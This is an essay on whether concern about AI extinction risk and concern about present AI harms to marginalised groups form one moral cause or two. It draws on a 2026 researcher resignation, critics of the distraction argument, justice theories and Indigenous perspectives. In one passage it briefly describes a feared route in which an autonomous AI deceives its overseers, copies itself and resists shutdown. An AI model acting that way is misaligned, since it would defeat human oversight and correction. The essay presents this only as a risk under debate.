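# Existential risk from AI and the harms of marginalised groups: one moral concern or two competing ones?

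## What does each side claim?

Some people fear that a future artificial intelligence (AI) system could escape human control and kill everyone. Others worry about the people AI systems harm today, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased program, or a family killed because software put their house on a target list. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about how these concerns relate. Some say they are the same concern for people who cannot protect themselves, applied to different dangers. Others say they compete, because the attention, money and laws devoted to preventing extinction are lost to people who are already suffering.

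The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and explained why on the social network X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he accused both companies of racing towards a self-improving "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and wrote that those who build it believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Journal's *Researcher quits leading AI company* reported that his post had over 65 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the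 chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Both men qualified the claim, though much of the coverage left this out. Coxon told CNN that current models could hack into systems and damage infrastructure but are not intelligent enough to cause extinction, and Hubinger called the risk from present models low. They fear a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Coxon proposed a temporary ban on making models more capable.

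Critics replied with the distraction argument, which holds that serious damage has already begun and that attention to existential risk takes limited resources away from these present harms. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argued that the worst uses of AI so far involve systems that obey the people who control them, and that speculation about rogue machines helps people avoid the subject. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argued that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe to see the havoc AI causes. An essay in Prospect quoted Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who warned against building regulation around "a future fantasy" while the technology already in use goes ungoverned.

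The exchange had a precedent in 2023. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). Within days, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, replied that the harms of AI are real and present and follow from what people and companies do with it. Gebru had lost her post as co-lead of Google's ethical AI team in 2020 after refusing to take her name off the paper; according to Time, she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. In May 2023 hundreds of experts signed the Statement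 on AI Risk, a single sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics objected again, and some suspected that the statement was a public relations exercise. By September 2026, when Coxon's resignation renewed the dispute, the idea that AI might threaten humanity's survival had spread well beyond the field. The data scientist David Shor, quoted in The Nation, reported that 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat" to humanity's survival, though that wording can include people who do not expect AI to cause extinction.

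### What the terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in much this way in a 2002 paper, though he wrote of intelligent life originating on Earth rather than humanity alone. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković treated such risks as the extreme end of a wider class of dangers that could seriously damage human well-being across the world. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would belong to the wider class, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if societies recovered. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might be one, even if it killed few people.

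Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) divides the feared routes from AI to such an outcome into two broad groups. People could use AI to design biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure, or an autonomous system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Bostrom's best-known illustration of the second route is a superintelligent machine that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips. The machine has no malice, but its designers never included human welfare among its aims.

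Critics sometimes use "existential" differently. Bristow and colleagues point out that researchers who study discrimination and labour also call a risk existential when it threatens the existence of a particular person or community. Two people who agree that AI is "an existential threat" can therefore mean different things.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the overriding one. Bristow and colleagues define longtermism more loosely, as the view that a person in the far future deserves the same moral weight as a person today. That view does not imply that the long-term future should be a priority. Someone can give every life equal weight, whenever it is lived, and still conclude that the best thing to do is to help people now, for instance because nobody can predict what will help in a thousand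 years. Fear of AI does not always concern the long term either, since Coxon was talking about 2030.

Present harms are harms that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest, surveillance, exploited labour and use in war. The common label "short-term harms" is a poor one because, as Bristow and colleagues note, bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future. Marginalised groups are people whom poverty, discrimination or exclusion leaves with less power to avoid harm or obtain redress. Present harms and the harms of marginalised groups only partly overlap. The author Mark O'Connell writes in The Irish Times that Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars from a $1.5 billion settlement with writers whose books it used illegally. He suffered a present harm, but he could seek redress through a class action.

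On 28 February 2026, in the first days of Iran's war with the United States, two missile strikes destroyed a school in the coastal Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 people. Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula*, an opinion column, relays a Bloomberg News investigation that traced the error largely to the Pentagon's overreliance on Maven, an AI targeting system from Palantir, combined with outdated intelligence about the site. Military planners were rushing to identify about 1,000 targets and had little time to check the list. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The US government has not accepted responsibility.

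It is harder to say how much of the blame belongs to the software. Outdated intelligence can mislead human analysts too, and according to Bloomberg the danger came from combining it with speed, on a scale that left people unable to check the results. An older case shows a more deliberate use, in which the tool did what its users wanted, if the reporting is right. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, that the Israeli army used an AI tool, Lavender, to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and systematically bombed those people at home, usually at night with their families present.

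### Four questions in one dispute

"Are these one concern or two?" sounds like a single question. It contains at least four:

1. Reasons: do the same moral reasons support both concerns?
2. Causes: do the harms come from the same sources, such as competition between companies or weak oversight?
3. Resources: do efforts against them draw on the same limited money, researchers, public attention and legislative time?
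4. Priority: which should come first when they conflict?

Suppose a charity has £1 million left for the year and two good applications. One would pay for lawyers to defend people whom a welfare agency's software has wrongly accused of fraud. The other would pay for research on keeping highly capable AI systems under control. A trustee may well think that both projects protect people who cannot protect themselves, that both dangers arise because organisations deploy software before anyone has tested it properly, and that both projects need the same £1 million. She could hold these views about reasons, causes and resources and still not know which project to fund. To decide, she would have to judge how likely and how large each harm is, how much difference £1 million would make, and whether help counts for more when it goes to people who are already badly off.

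Conversely, a legislator might see no moral connection between a biased hiring tool and a superintelligence, but find that one law on independent testing reduces both dangers. He wouldn't need to rank them until the law's budget ran short.

In much of the 2026 dispute, people answer one of these questions as if it were another. Stilgoe's complaint is about resources, that regulators who plan for superintelligence will neglect existing systems. Coxon's statement that no other human activity is as dangerous is about priority. Marcetic's observation that the havoc is already here is about timing, and it would still hold even if Hubinger's estimate were correct.

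### A map of the positions

Coxon argues that existential risk comes first. His argument depends on two contested premises, the scale of the risk and the short time he thinks is left. In his view, if everyone could die in the next few years, other problems with AI have to wait.

Gebru holds that present harms come first. She told CNN, as reported in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, that talk of hypothetical autonomous machines and rivalry between states draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and the concentration of power. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she called claims of existential risk overblown and accused technology executives of marketing faulty systems as all-powerful while lobbying to regulate themselves and so avoid liability under existing laws.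 Strong evidence that extinction is likely would weaken her case for putting present harms first, but not her demand that companies answer in court for what their products do.

Others see the two concerns as one. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* comes close to this view. It argues that AI risks many kinds of catastrophic harm, whether or not it leads to extinction, and that the problem is how much power private companies have over the human future. This connects the concerns through a shared cause, whereas the continuity argument is that concern for vulnerable people gives the same kind of moral reason to reduce existential risk. A person can accept either argument without the other.

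Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which issued the 2023 statement, treats the two concerns as separate and wants action on both. When the statement came out, he named systemic bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent risks of AI, and said that societies can manage several risks at once, "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". This is plausible for whole societies, but less helpful to a trustee who has only one grant to give.

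Finally, some people reject existential risk from AI as implausible. O'Connell spent months among people who feared it while researching a book published in 2017. He did not believe them then and still does not. He sees the AI apocalypse as a metaphor for unrestrained capitalism, and he observes that investors will want to own a product powerful enough to end humanity. This explains why companies might welcome the fear, but it does not show that the fear is mistaken. O'Connell does take seriously the reported attempts to make biological weapons with Claude's help.

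### Why two camps are too few

Views in this debate do not sort neatly into the two camps that reporters usually describe. Bristow and colleagues set out the stereotype to dispute it. In it, a camp they label "Ethics" cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, traces these problems to society and dismisses recent claims about AI as hype. A camp they label "Alignment" cares about extinction, sees the problem as technical and believes the hype. People also disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether it is dangerous to publish powerful models for anyone to use, and many hold combinations of views that fit neither label. Security professionals, open-source developers and most people outside the rich countries also have no obvious place in this scheme.

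Bristow and colleagues also find much common ground between the two supposed camps. Members of both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, doubt that companies take their responsibilities seriously, and support many of the same policies. Part of their disagreement is factual, about how likely it is that anyone will build autonomous systems that people cannot control. Two people with identical values will set different priorities if one puts the danger at 10 per cent and the other near zero, so a difference in priorities does not by itself show that those who fear extinction do not care about the poor, or that their critics do not care about humanity. According to Bristow and colleagues, values differ too, with one side inclined to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other to attend first to those who carry the heaviest burdens. They argue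 from examples and have no survey, so they can show that mixed positions exist but not how common they are.

More examples appeared in the autumn of 2026. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators. Richard Seymour, a radical writer at the opposite end of politics, also called the inflated threat a form of corporate hype. The Nation stressed present harms but conceded that the researchers' fears are more than fearmongering, and it argued for nationalising AI companies. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that Marcus, a well-known sceptic about the abilities of current AI, thought Coxon exaggerated what AI will do soon but found the account of thinking inside the laboratories disconcerting and plausible.

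Alex Turner is harder still to place. He worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind and resigned in July 2026 after Google let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose, with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes how his campaign inside the company had begun over a different issue. After Department of Homeland Security officers shot dead at least two people in January, he set out to stop Google selling cloud services to the parts of the department involved. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he asked senior people known for caring about AI ethics and safety to act, and that nearly all of them declined. Two months after he left, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* listed him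 among nine researchers and executives warning of extinction. His profession and that warning would put him in the Alignment camp, but he spent the first half of the year campaigning on the other camp's concerns.

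## Does concern for disadvantaged people lead to concern about existential risk?

The continuity argument starts from people whom critics of AI already want to protect, such as job applicants whom biased software rejects, and ends with superintelligence. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Everyone has a moral reason to protect people from serious harm, above all people who lack the power to avoid it or to obtain redress.
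2. Advanced AI creates a real risk of human extinction, or of a lesser catastrophe on a global scale.
3. Either event would seriously harm people who are disadvantaged today, and they have little power to prevent it.
4. Governments, companies and researchers can reduce the risk.
5. Therefore, concern for disadvantaged people gives a reason to reduce existential risk from AI.

Steps 2 and 4 are factual claims. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent, well below Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years alone. O'Connell, who thinks the danger implausible, would reject step 2. For anyone who accepts even the lower figure, the argument depends on step 3 and on what kind of moral complaint it gives disadvantaged people. There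 are four ways to answer that question.

### Four routes

The simplest argument that it does is that extinction would kill disadvantaged people along with everyone else. The dead would include everyone who lives in poverty and everyone who is disabled. *We Have to Include Everyone* (Wells-Jensen and Beard, 2023) cites an estimate that about 1.6 billion people are disabled. The argument is true, but it gives the poor no closer connection to the risk than billionaires have. It can also be used to dismiss present harms, which many critics resent. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that once everyone is extinct, all these other issues cease to matter. Silva, a researcher in Brazil, objects that by this reasoning harm to one part of humanity, such as Black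 people, never counts as a catastrophe, however severe it is.

A catastrophe that left survivors would affect people less evenly, because richer people could afford to move away from danger and to buy medicine and stored food. Poor countries also have less to fall back on. Singh and Vale argue in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* that former colonies often lack the welfare systems and strong institutions that would absorb a shock. One of their examples is the Philippines, where chatbots threaten call-centre jobs that many households depend on. They are writing about ordinary economic disruption, but a country that struggles to cope with the loss of an industry would struggle far more with a collapse of world trade.

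The third route concerns who creates the risk and who bears it. In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over three anonymous rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but placed most of the responsibility for acting on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard, in which the people who decide how much risk to take do not bear its full consequences. The survey supports the claim that others impose the risk on the public, but it does not show that the poor bear more of it, because its categories do not separate rich members of the public from poor ones.

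It is harder to say exactly why imposing a risk is wrong. If endangering people always required their consent, nobody could drive a car. Drivers can justify the risk because they impose similar risks on one another and can all use the roads. AI companies cannot offer that justification to a smallholder in Malawi, who puts their staff at no risk, owns none of their shares and cannot vote for the legislators who regulate them. A more workable principle is that imposing a serious risk on people wrongs them unless they share fairly in the benefits and have some institution through which they could refuse. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic can hardly claim ignorance of the risk, since they signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk.

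It is less certain that the poor would gain least from AI. Reliable medical advice by phone could be worth more to a smallholder than to a Californian with a family doctor. But such benefits would not make up for being left out of decisions, and poor countries have so far had very little say in the decisions that create existential risk or in the research on it. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found none from Africa or South America. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) reports that only 1.1 per cent of the English-language academic publications on the subject in one database came from Africa.

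The last route is through concern about the centralisation of power, which the expert panel consulted by Saeri and colleagues placed among the five most severe risks from AI. The experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at more than 10 per cent, even if governments and companies took pragmatic measures against it. The survey sets a low threshold for "catastrophe", since losses of more than $100 billion would qualify even without any deaths.

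On this view, the rejected job applicant and the person who fears extinction both complain that an organisation they cannot hold to account has made a decision about their lives. Their complaints have the same cause, but they share a moral reason only if unaccountable power is objectionable in itself.

Silva gives the example of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which set out the abilities a model must show before the company has to add safeguards. Companies write these frameworks without democratic deliberation. Most cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control but set no threshold for racial discrimination, although Silva notes that NVIDIA and Cohere do cover discrimination. The same executives decide how much danger everyone else must accept and whether discrimination counts as a danger at all. The route does not cover dangers that come from power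 being spread too widely, such as a lone extremist using a freely available model to design a pathogen.

### Why the same disaster kills unequally

Disaster researchers explain unequal losses with a simple formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply the distinction between hazard, vulnerability and exposure to existential risk. A hazard is an external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness within human systems that makes them more likely to fail. Exposure is how much of what is vulnerable the hazard reaches, and in what way. In an earthquake, the tremor is the hazard, the people living near the fault are exposed, and badly built houses make them vulnerable. The same tremor does little damage in an empty desert or in a city of sound buildings.

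Because the terms multiply, lowering any one of them lowers the risk. For AI, Jecker and colleagues suggest reducing the hazard through a safety culture inside companies, exposure by building safety into systems early, and vulnerability by preparing for crises. A 2023 report by the United Nations' disaster office applied similar reasoning to many more hazards. According to *What could go wrong?*, the UN report examined 302 and identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe if they combined with matching weaknesses.

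Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" to mean the weaknesses of whole societies, such as failing institutions or distrust of the authorities. Singh and Vale connect this to inequality, pointing out that societies differ in how exposed and vulnerable they are, so the same hazard can threaten the survival of one population and only inconvenience another.

Suppose someone uses AI to design a virus, and the pandemic kills 10 per cent of the world's eight billion people. Sundaram and Mani give a loss of at least that size as a mark of global catastrophe. Suppose also that it kills 2 per cent of the richest fifth of humanity and 12 per cent of everyone else. The virus is the same for both groups, but their exposure and vulnerability differ. Among the richest fifth, many of whom can work from home, 20 per cent catch it, and 10 per cent of those infected die, because hospitals have room for them.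 Among everyone else, 30 per cent catch it, and 40 per cent of those infected die. Their exposure is one and a half times as high and their vulnerability four times as high, so their death rate is six times as high.

| | Richest fifth | Everyone else | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.6 billion | 6.4 billion | 8 billion |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 32 million (2%) | 768 million (12%) | 800 million (10%) |
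| Deaths in extinction | 1.6 billion (100%) | 6.4 billion (100%) | 8 billion (100%) |

The poorer four-fifths of humanity suffer 96 per cent of the deaths. For injuries among the survivors, Wells-Jensen and Beard use a rule of thumb that natural disasters injure about three people for every one they kill, and wars about nine. At those ratios, a catastrophe of this size would injure between 2.4 billion people and all 7.2 billion survivors. The ratios vary a great deal even between ordinary disasters, as Wells-Jensen and Beard acknowledge, and may not hold for a pandemic. Still, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would probably leave an enormous number of people newly disabled, in societies with little capacity to care for them.

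The sixfold gap disappears in extinction because exposure and vulnerability both reach 100 per cent for everyone, however much money they have. But eight times as many people in the poorer group die as in the pandemic.

### What theories of justice can say about it

Someone who cares only about equality of outcomes can condemn the pandemic, because it kills poor people at six times the rate of rich people, but will find nothing unequal in extinction. They would even have to admit that extinction is better in one respect, since it closes the gap by killing the 98 per cent of rich people who would have survived the pandemic. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it is one reason few egalitarians treat equality as the only thing that matters.

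Prioritarians avoid the problem because they hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how others fare. Saving the life of someone who has had very little therefore matters a great deal, whatever happens to the billionaire. For them extinction is far worse than the pandemic, because it also kills all the badly off people the pandemic would have spared.

People who believe in rights against imposed risk also object, but for a different reason. They think each person has a separate claim against whoever endangers her, and that this claim is no weaker because eight billion others have it too. They can also point to an inequality that the table leaves out: although everyone would die, only a few people would have decided to take the risk and expected to profit from it. Egalitarians who care about power between people, and not only about how their lives turn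 out, can make the same objection.

None of these objections depends on the interests of people not yet born. The continuity argument can therefore appeal to people who reject longtermism, provided they think the danger could arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today.

### Why climate justice left extinction out

McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, asks why philosophers who write about climate justice have hardly mentioned extinction, even though climate protesters have talked about it for years. Some longtermists say that warming is unlikely to cause human extinction, which could explain the neglect. McLaughlin finds their confidence unjustified, because there is little research on very high temperatures and because warming could make societies collapse indirectly, through war or disease. In any case, the philosophers were already neglecting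 extinction before most of these claims appeared.

McLaughlin finds a better explanation in how the philosophers frame their problem. Most of them debate how to share the costs of cutting emissions and adapting to warming. That first requires a limit on how much damage from warming is acceptable, which Simon Caney, one of these philosophers, calls the Just Target. The limit could be strict, ruling out warming that worsens inequality, or more modest, requiring only that everyone can still obtain basic goods such as food, education and healthcare. Darrel Moellendorf's proposal, usually considered the least demanding, is that warming must not set back the effort to end global poverty. All of these limits forbid damage far milder than extinction. If governments kept to any of them, warming would not cause extinction, so the philosophers had no need to discuss it.

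But governments have not kept to them. Moellendorf himself writes that warming above 1.5°C would be unjust because it would prolong poverty, and that the world will probably exceed that level without substantial geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate). McLaughlin therefore turns to nonideal theory, which asks what people should do when others fail to do their duty. He considers three ways extinction could be relevant there.

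The first appeals to the value of humanity itself, which the philosopher Johann Frick attributes to its capacity for language, rational thought, morality, art and science. He argues that this value gives each generation some reason to keep humanity going. McLaughlin doubts that this reason adds much to the duty to prevent the immense suffering that would come with any climate-driven extinction. He also suspects that including rational thought and science in the list reflects one culture's idea of what matters, and that talk of a single "humanity" hides the injustices that divide people.

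The second argument draws on Samuel Scheffler, who imagines that everyone becomes infertile but still lives out a natural life. Scheffler thinks people would find much of what they do pointless, so whoever threatens the human future also harms people now living. McLaughlin thinks this argument is promising but uncertain. Many young people report severe anxiety about the climate, but most have not developed the apathy that Scheffler predicts, and their anxiety may come from fear for themselves and their families.

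McLaughlin prefers the third, which concerns resistance. The possibility that climate change will end in catastrophe may affect what protesters are entitled to do about it. Andreas Malm, for instance, has defended letting down the tyres of high-emission SUVs, as long as the owners know about it. McLaughlin worries that an appeal to extinction could be used to justify any militant action, and that a small militant group could weaken a mass movement. He does not claim to have made a definitive case for any of the three. He also has reservations about the term "existential risk", partly because many Indigenous peoples have already lived through the loss of their world.

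His explanation for the silence does not apply to AI. The harms of climate change lie roughly on one scale, so a limit strict enough to protect the poor also prevents extinction. AI's harms do not lie on a single scale, because a company could remove all bias from its hiring software and still build a system that nobody can control. Philosophers who work out what justice requires of AI companies therefore cannot assume that rules against discrimination will also prevent extinction. They have to address extinction directly, even in an ideal theory that assumes everyone will comply.

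Two of his three proposals may be weaker when the threat is AI. Frick's has an extra difficulty because a superintelligence might have more of the listed capacities than people do. Someone who valued only those capacities could regard it as humanity's successor and its arrival as no loss. Silva's objection also bears on this proposal. Following the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, Silva argues that the modern West defined the human being by rationality and used that definition to treat Black and Indigenous people as less than human. Scheffler's argument adds less if Coxon is right about the timing, since people who expect an AI system to kill them by 2030 have a more pressing complaint than loss of meaning.

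The case for resistance applies best to AI, and so does McLaughlin's worry about it. An employee who believes that her company may cause extinction has a stronger case for breaking a confidentiality agreement than one who merely dislikes its products. But others can use the same emergency to excuse very different conduct. McLaughlin notes that advocates of geoengineering sometimes present a risky technology as the lesser evil. AI developers can similarly reason that someone will build a superintelligence, so it had better be them.

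### Two objections

Many people who fear extinction from AI would be surprised to hear that preventing it is a cause for marginalised people. They usually stress that it threatens everybody, like a full-scale nuclear war, in which privilege would help very little. They are right about extinction, as the table shows, but that only rules out the argument that depends on unequal death rates. A poor person who dies with everyone else has still lost her life, and others have still gambled with it without asking her. The objection is more serious for someone who also believes that AI will either kill everyone or turn out well, because that leaves no unequal catastrophe to worry about. That is a strong assumption, though, given how many ways powerful technology can go partly wrong.

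The other objection is that the argument covers too many threats. A large asteroid would also kill the poor, and a somewhat smaller one would probably kill more of them than of the rich. If that is enough to make preventing asteroid strikes a "cause of the marginalised", then so is preventing any universal threat, and the phrase no longer distinguishes some causes from others.

Poor people have an interest in asteroid defence, so anyone who cares about them has some reason to support it. But complaints about imposed risk and unaccountable power apply only to dangers that some people create for others. Campaigners can therefore call AI or climate change an injustice, but not an asteroid, because nobody creates that danger. Climate change is the clearer case, because the poorest countries have emitted the least and suffer the most. For AI, there is good evidence that responsibility is unequal,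 but the evidence that suffering in a future catastrophe would be unequal rests mainly on analogy with other disasters.

### Who makes the argument

It would help this argument if disadvantaged people made it themselves, rather than only having others make it on their behalf. Some do, though often about a danger other than AI. McLaughlin quotes a 2020 open letter to world leaders from Nemonte Nenquimo, who co-founded an Indigenous-led alliance against rainforest destruction in Ecuador. Nenquimo treats defending her community and defending everyone's survival as one struggle, writing that Indigenous peoples are fighting for their way of life, their rivers and "life on Earth".

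Wells-Jensen, who is blind, and Beard, who is legally blind and neurodivergent, write that groups struggling for social justice share a "common cause" in building more inclusive futures, and that this cause can extend to everyone when those futures are also safer. They mostly argue that humanity's survival is a reason for inclusion, rather than the reverse. When Wells-Jensen visited a school drama class, pupils improvised a scene about a house fire with a blind companion. In every version someone rescued the blind person, although a blind person may well be the best guide to the door in a dark room full of smoke. Wells-Jensen and Beard argue that humanity makes the same mistake when it treats disabled people as a burden in a catastrophe and ignores their knowledge of coping with hostile surroundings. Their history of AI includes Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 of the danger if computers became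 better thinkers than people. A few months later the police began to pursue him for his relationship with a man, and he died in 1954.

Their point suggests a correction to the first step of the continuity argument. People who "lack the power" to avoid harm are often capable of acting, and lack power because others have shut them out. A writer in Flux (2023) similarly suggests that the search for a way out of AI's existential threat should begin with people who already know its devastating effects.

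Others accept much of this reasoning but reject the priority it gives to existential risk. Singh and Vale agree that people in poorer countries are more vulnerable to existential risk. But they conclude that the military, economic and environmental dangers AI now poses to those countries deserve greater concern, and that focusing on a distant AI apocalypse distracts from them. Silva goes further and argues that nobody can achieve safety while racism against Black people goes unaddressed.

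This disagreement is possible because the five steps give a reason to reduce existential risk but do not rank it against other aims. The trustee with £1 million could accept every step and still pay for the lawyers, if she thought the research was unlikely to make AI systems easier to control.

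## Can today's harms amount to existential risk or lead to it?

Singh and Vale rank the present dangers to poorer countries above a distant apocalypse, and argue that some of those dangers are already existential for the people who face them. Other researchers claim that harms such as disinformation and mass surveillance could weaken societies until a catastrophe destroys them. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other. A mistaken air strike is existential for the family it kills, even if it has no effect on humanity's survival. Widespread false news could help to end civilisation without ruining any one reader's life.

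### Existential for the people who suffer them

Singh and Vale complain that most people picture existential risks as "one-hit knock-outs" such as asteroids. They argue that people in the Global South (loosely, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) already face three kinds of risk that are as large and as morally serious as the risk from superintelligence.

The military risk comes from weapons that select targets partly or wholly without human control. Rich countries develop them and mostly use them against people in poorer ones. Singh and Vale cite Israeli and American operations in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa, and a 2021 report by United Nations experts on weapons in Libya that could seek out retreating troops by themselves after launch. The economic risk is that automation removes companies' reason for moving work to low-wage countries. According to a Bloomberg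 report they quote, call centres used chatbots less than 10 per cent of the time before the Covid pandemic and almost 25 per cent of the time by early 2021. Losing an income can threaten a household's survival. The environmental risk comes from mining and electronic waste. Rich countries send much of this waste to poorer ones whose regulators lack money and strong laws. Pollution from both may eventually force people to leave their homes.

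These harms are serious, but Singh and Vale do not show that they are on the scale of extinction. They give no death totals, and their earliest study of civilian casualties, from 2012, is about drones, most of which people flew by remote control. The loss of call-centre work could ruin many Filipino households without threatening the survival of the Filipino people.

Singh and Vale's philosophical argument is stronger, because it uses Bostrom's own categories. One of his types of existential catastrophe is "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity (roughly, the most advanced technology it could ever have) in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They propose that this should include a world where avoiding a hostile superintelligence, or even building a benevolent one, brings ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable people.

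A flawed realisation in Bostrom's sense must be "irremediably" flawed, so misery that later generations could end would not qualify, though it would be a terrible injustice. It might qualify if the owners of AI no longer needed anyone else as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, because the poor would then have no way to force a change. Singh and Vale do not show that today's poverty is permanent in this way, but they do show that anyone who accepts Bostrom's definition has to worry about a technologically advanced civilisation that leaves much of humanity permanently destitute.

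The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the harms themselves. She founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaigning organisation, after face detection software failed to find her dark-skinned face but found a white mask she put on. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her 2023 book, she denies that AI is an existential risk as a superintelligent agent. When she hears "x-risk", short for "existential risk", she thinks of people whom AI systems harm now, whom she calls "excoded".

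Buolamwini's argument rests on structural violence, a term the sociologist Johan Galtung coined for the way institutions and social structures harm people by keeping them from meeting their basic needs. This harm can occur without anyone attacking the victim or wishing them ill. Different AI systems can give the same person low priority at a hospital, rule them out for an organ transplant, and lead a landlord to reject them. Each decision can shorten the person's life, which is why Buolamwini writes that "AI systems can kill us slowly". The Sociological Review's *Predicted benefits, proven harms* similarly describes AI as scaling up the violence that bureaucracies already do, for instance when hospitals use it to decide which patients to treat first.

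Deaths of this kind are hard to count. A doctor will record the disease as the cause of death, not the algorithm that delayed treatment. Human administrators discriminate too, so only the harm beyond what they would have caused is due to AI. The total is therefore uncertain, but that is no reason to think it is small.

In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Connecting global conversations on ethical AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in Nairobi, Buolamwini extends the argument to the people whose work and resources go into AI. She speaks of "blood AI", by analogy with blood diamonds, and gives the example of Kenyan content moderators who review traumatic material for low pay. She adds that data centres compete with local people for water and electricity but need few staff once they are running. Reading about such harms also wears people down, and the analysts who read the reports her organisation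 receives last about a year.

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, brought the argument into international politics in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she was due at the British government's summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence. She then asked whether AI's harms are not also existential for an elderly man thrown off his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, or a democracy whose citizens can no longer tell fact from fiction. She wanted "AI safety" to cover the full spectrum of these risks. She said that present threats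 "feel existential" to many people, which does not commit her to the view that they are as large as a threat to everyone.

### Peoples who have already lost a world

Some Indigenous writers make a stronger claim than Harris, because they describe the destruction of whole societies. Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, discusses stories of climate apocalypse in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*. Colonial powers have already inflicted on Indigenous peoples the ecosystem collapse, economic ruin, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that many people dread. Whyte quotes two scholars who put the loss of Indigenous life in the Americas at 50 million people.

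In the nineteenth century, the US government forced some Potawatomi communities to move from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, about 1,000 miles away. Whyte (2019) discusses this as one of several cases in *Climate Change* and explains that they had to adjust rapidly to a completely different ecosystem and climate. They also lost the plants and animals around which they had organised their lives. An analyst whom Whyte cites says that, for many Indigenous peoples, losing access to an important species in this way is comparable to the species becoming extinct.

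Whyte quotes the scholar Larry Gross: "Indians survived the apocalypse". Whyte thinks that earlier generations would have seen the present as a dystopia in which their descendants have "dramatically curtailed collective agency". This loss of agency is very close to the permanent and drastic loss of potential in Bostrom's definition, though it happened to some peoples and not to all of humanity.

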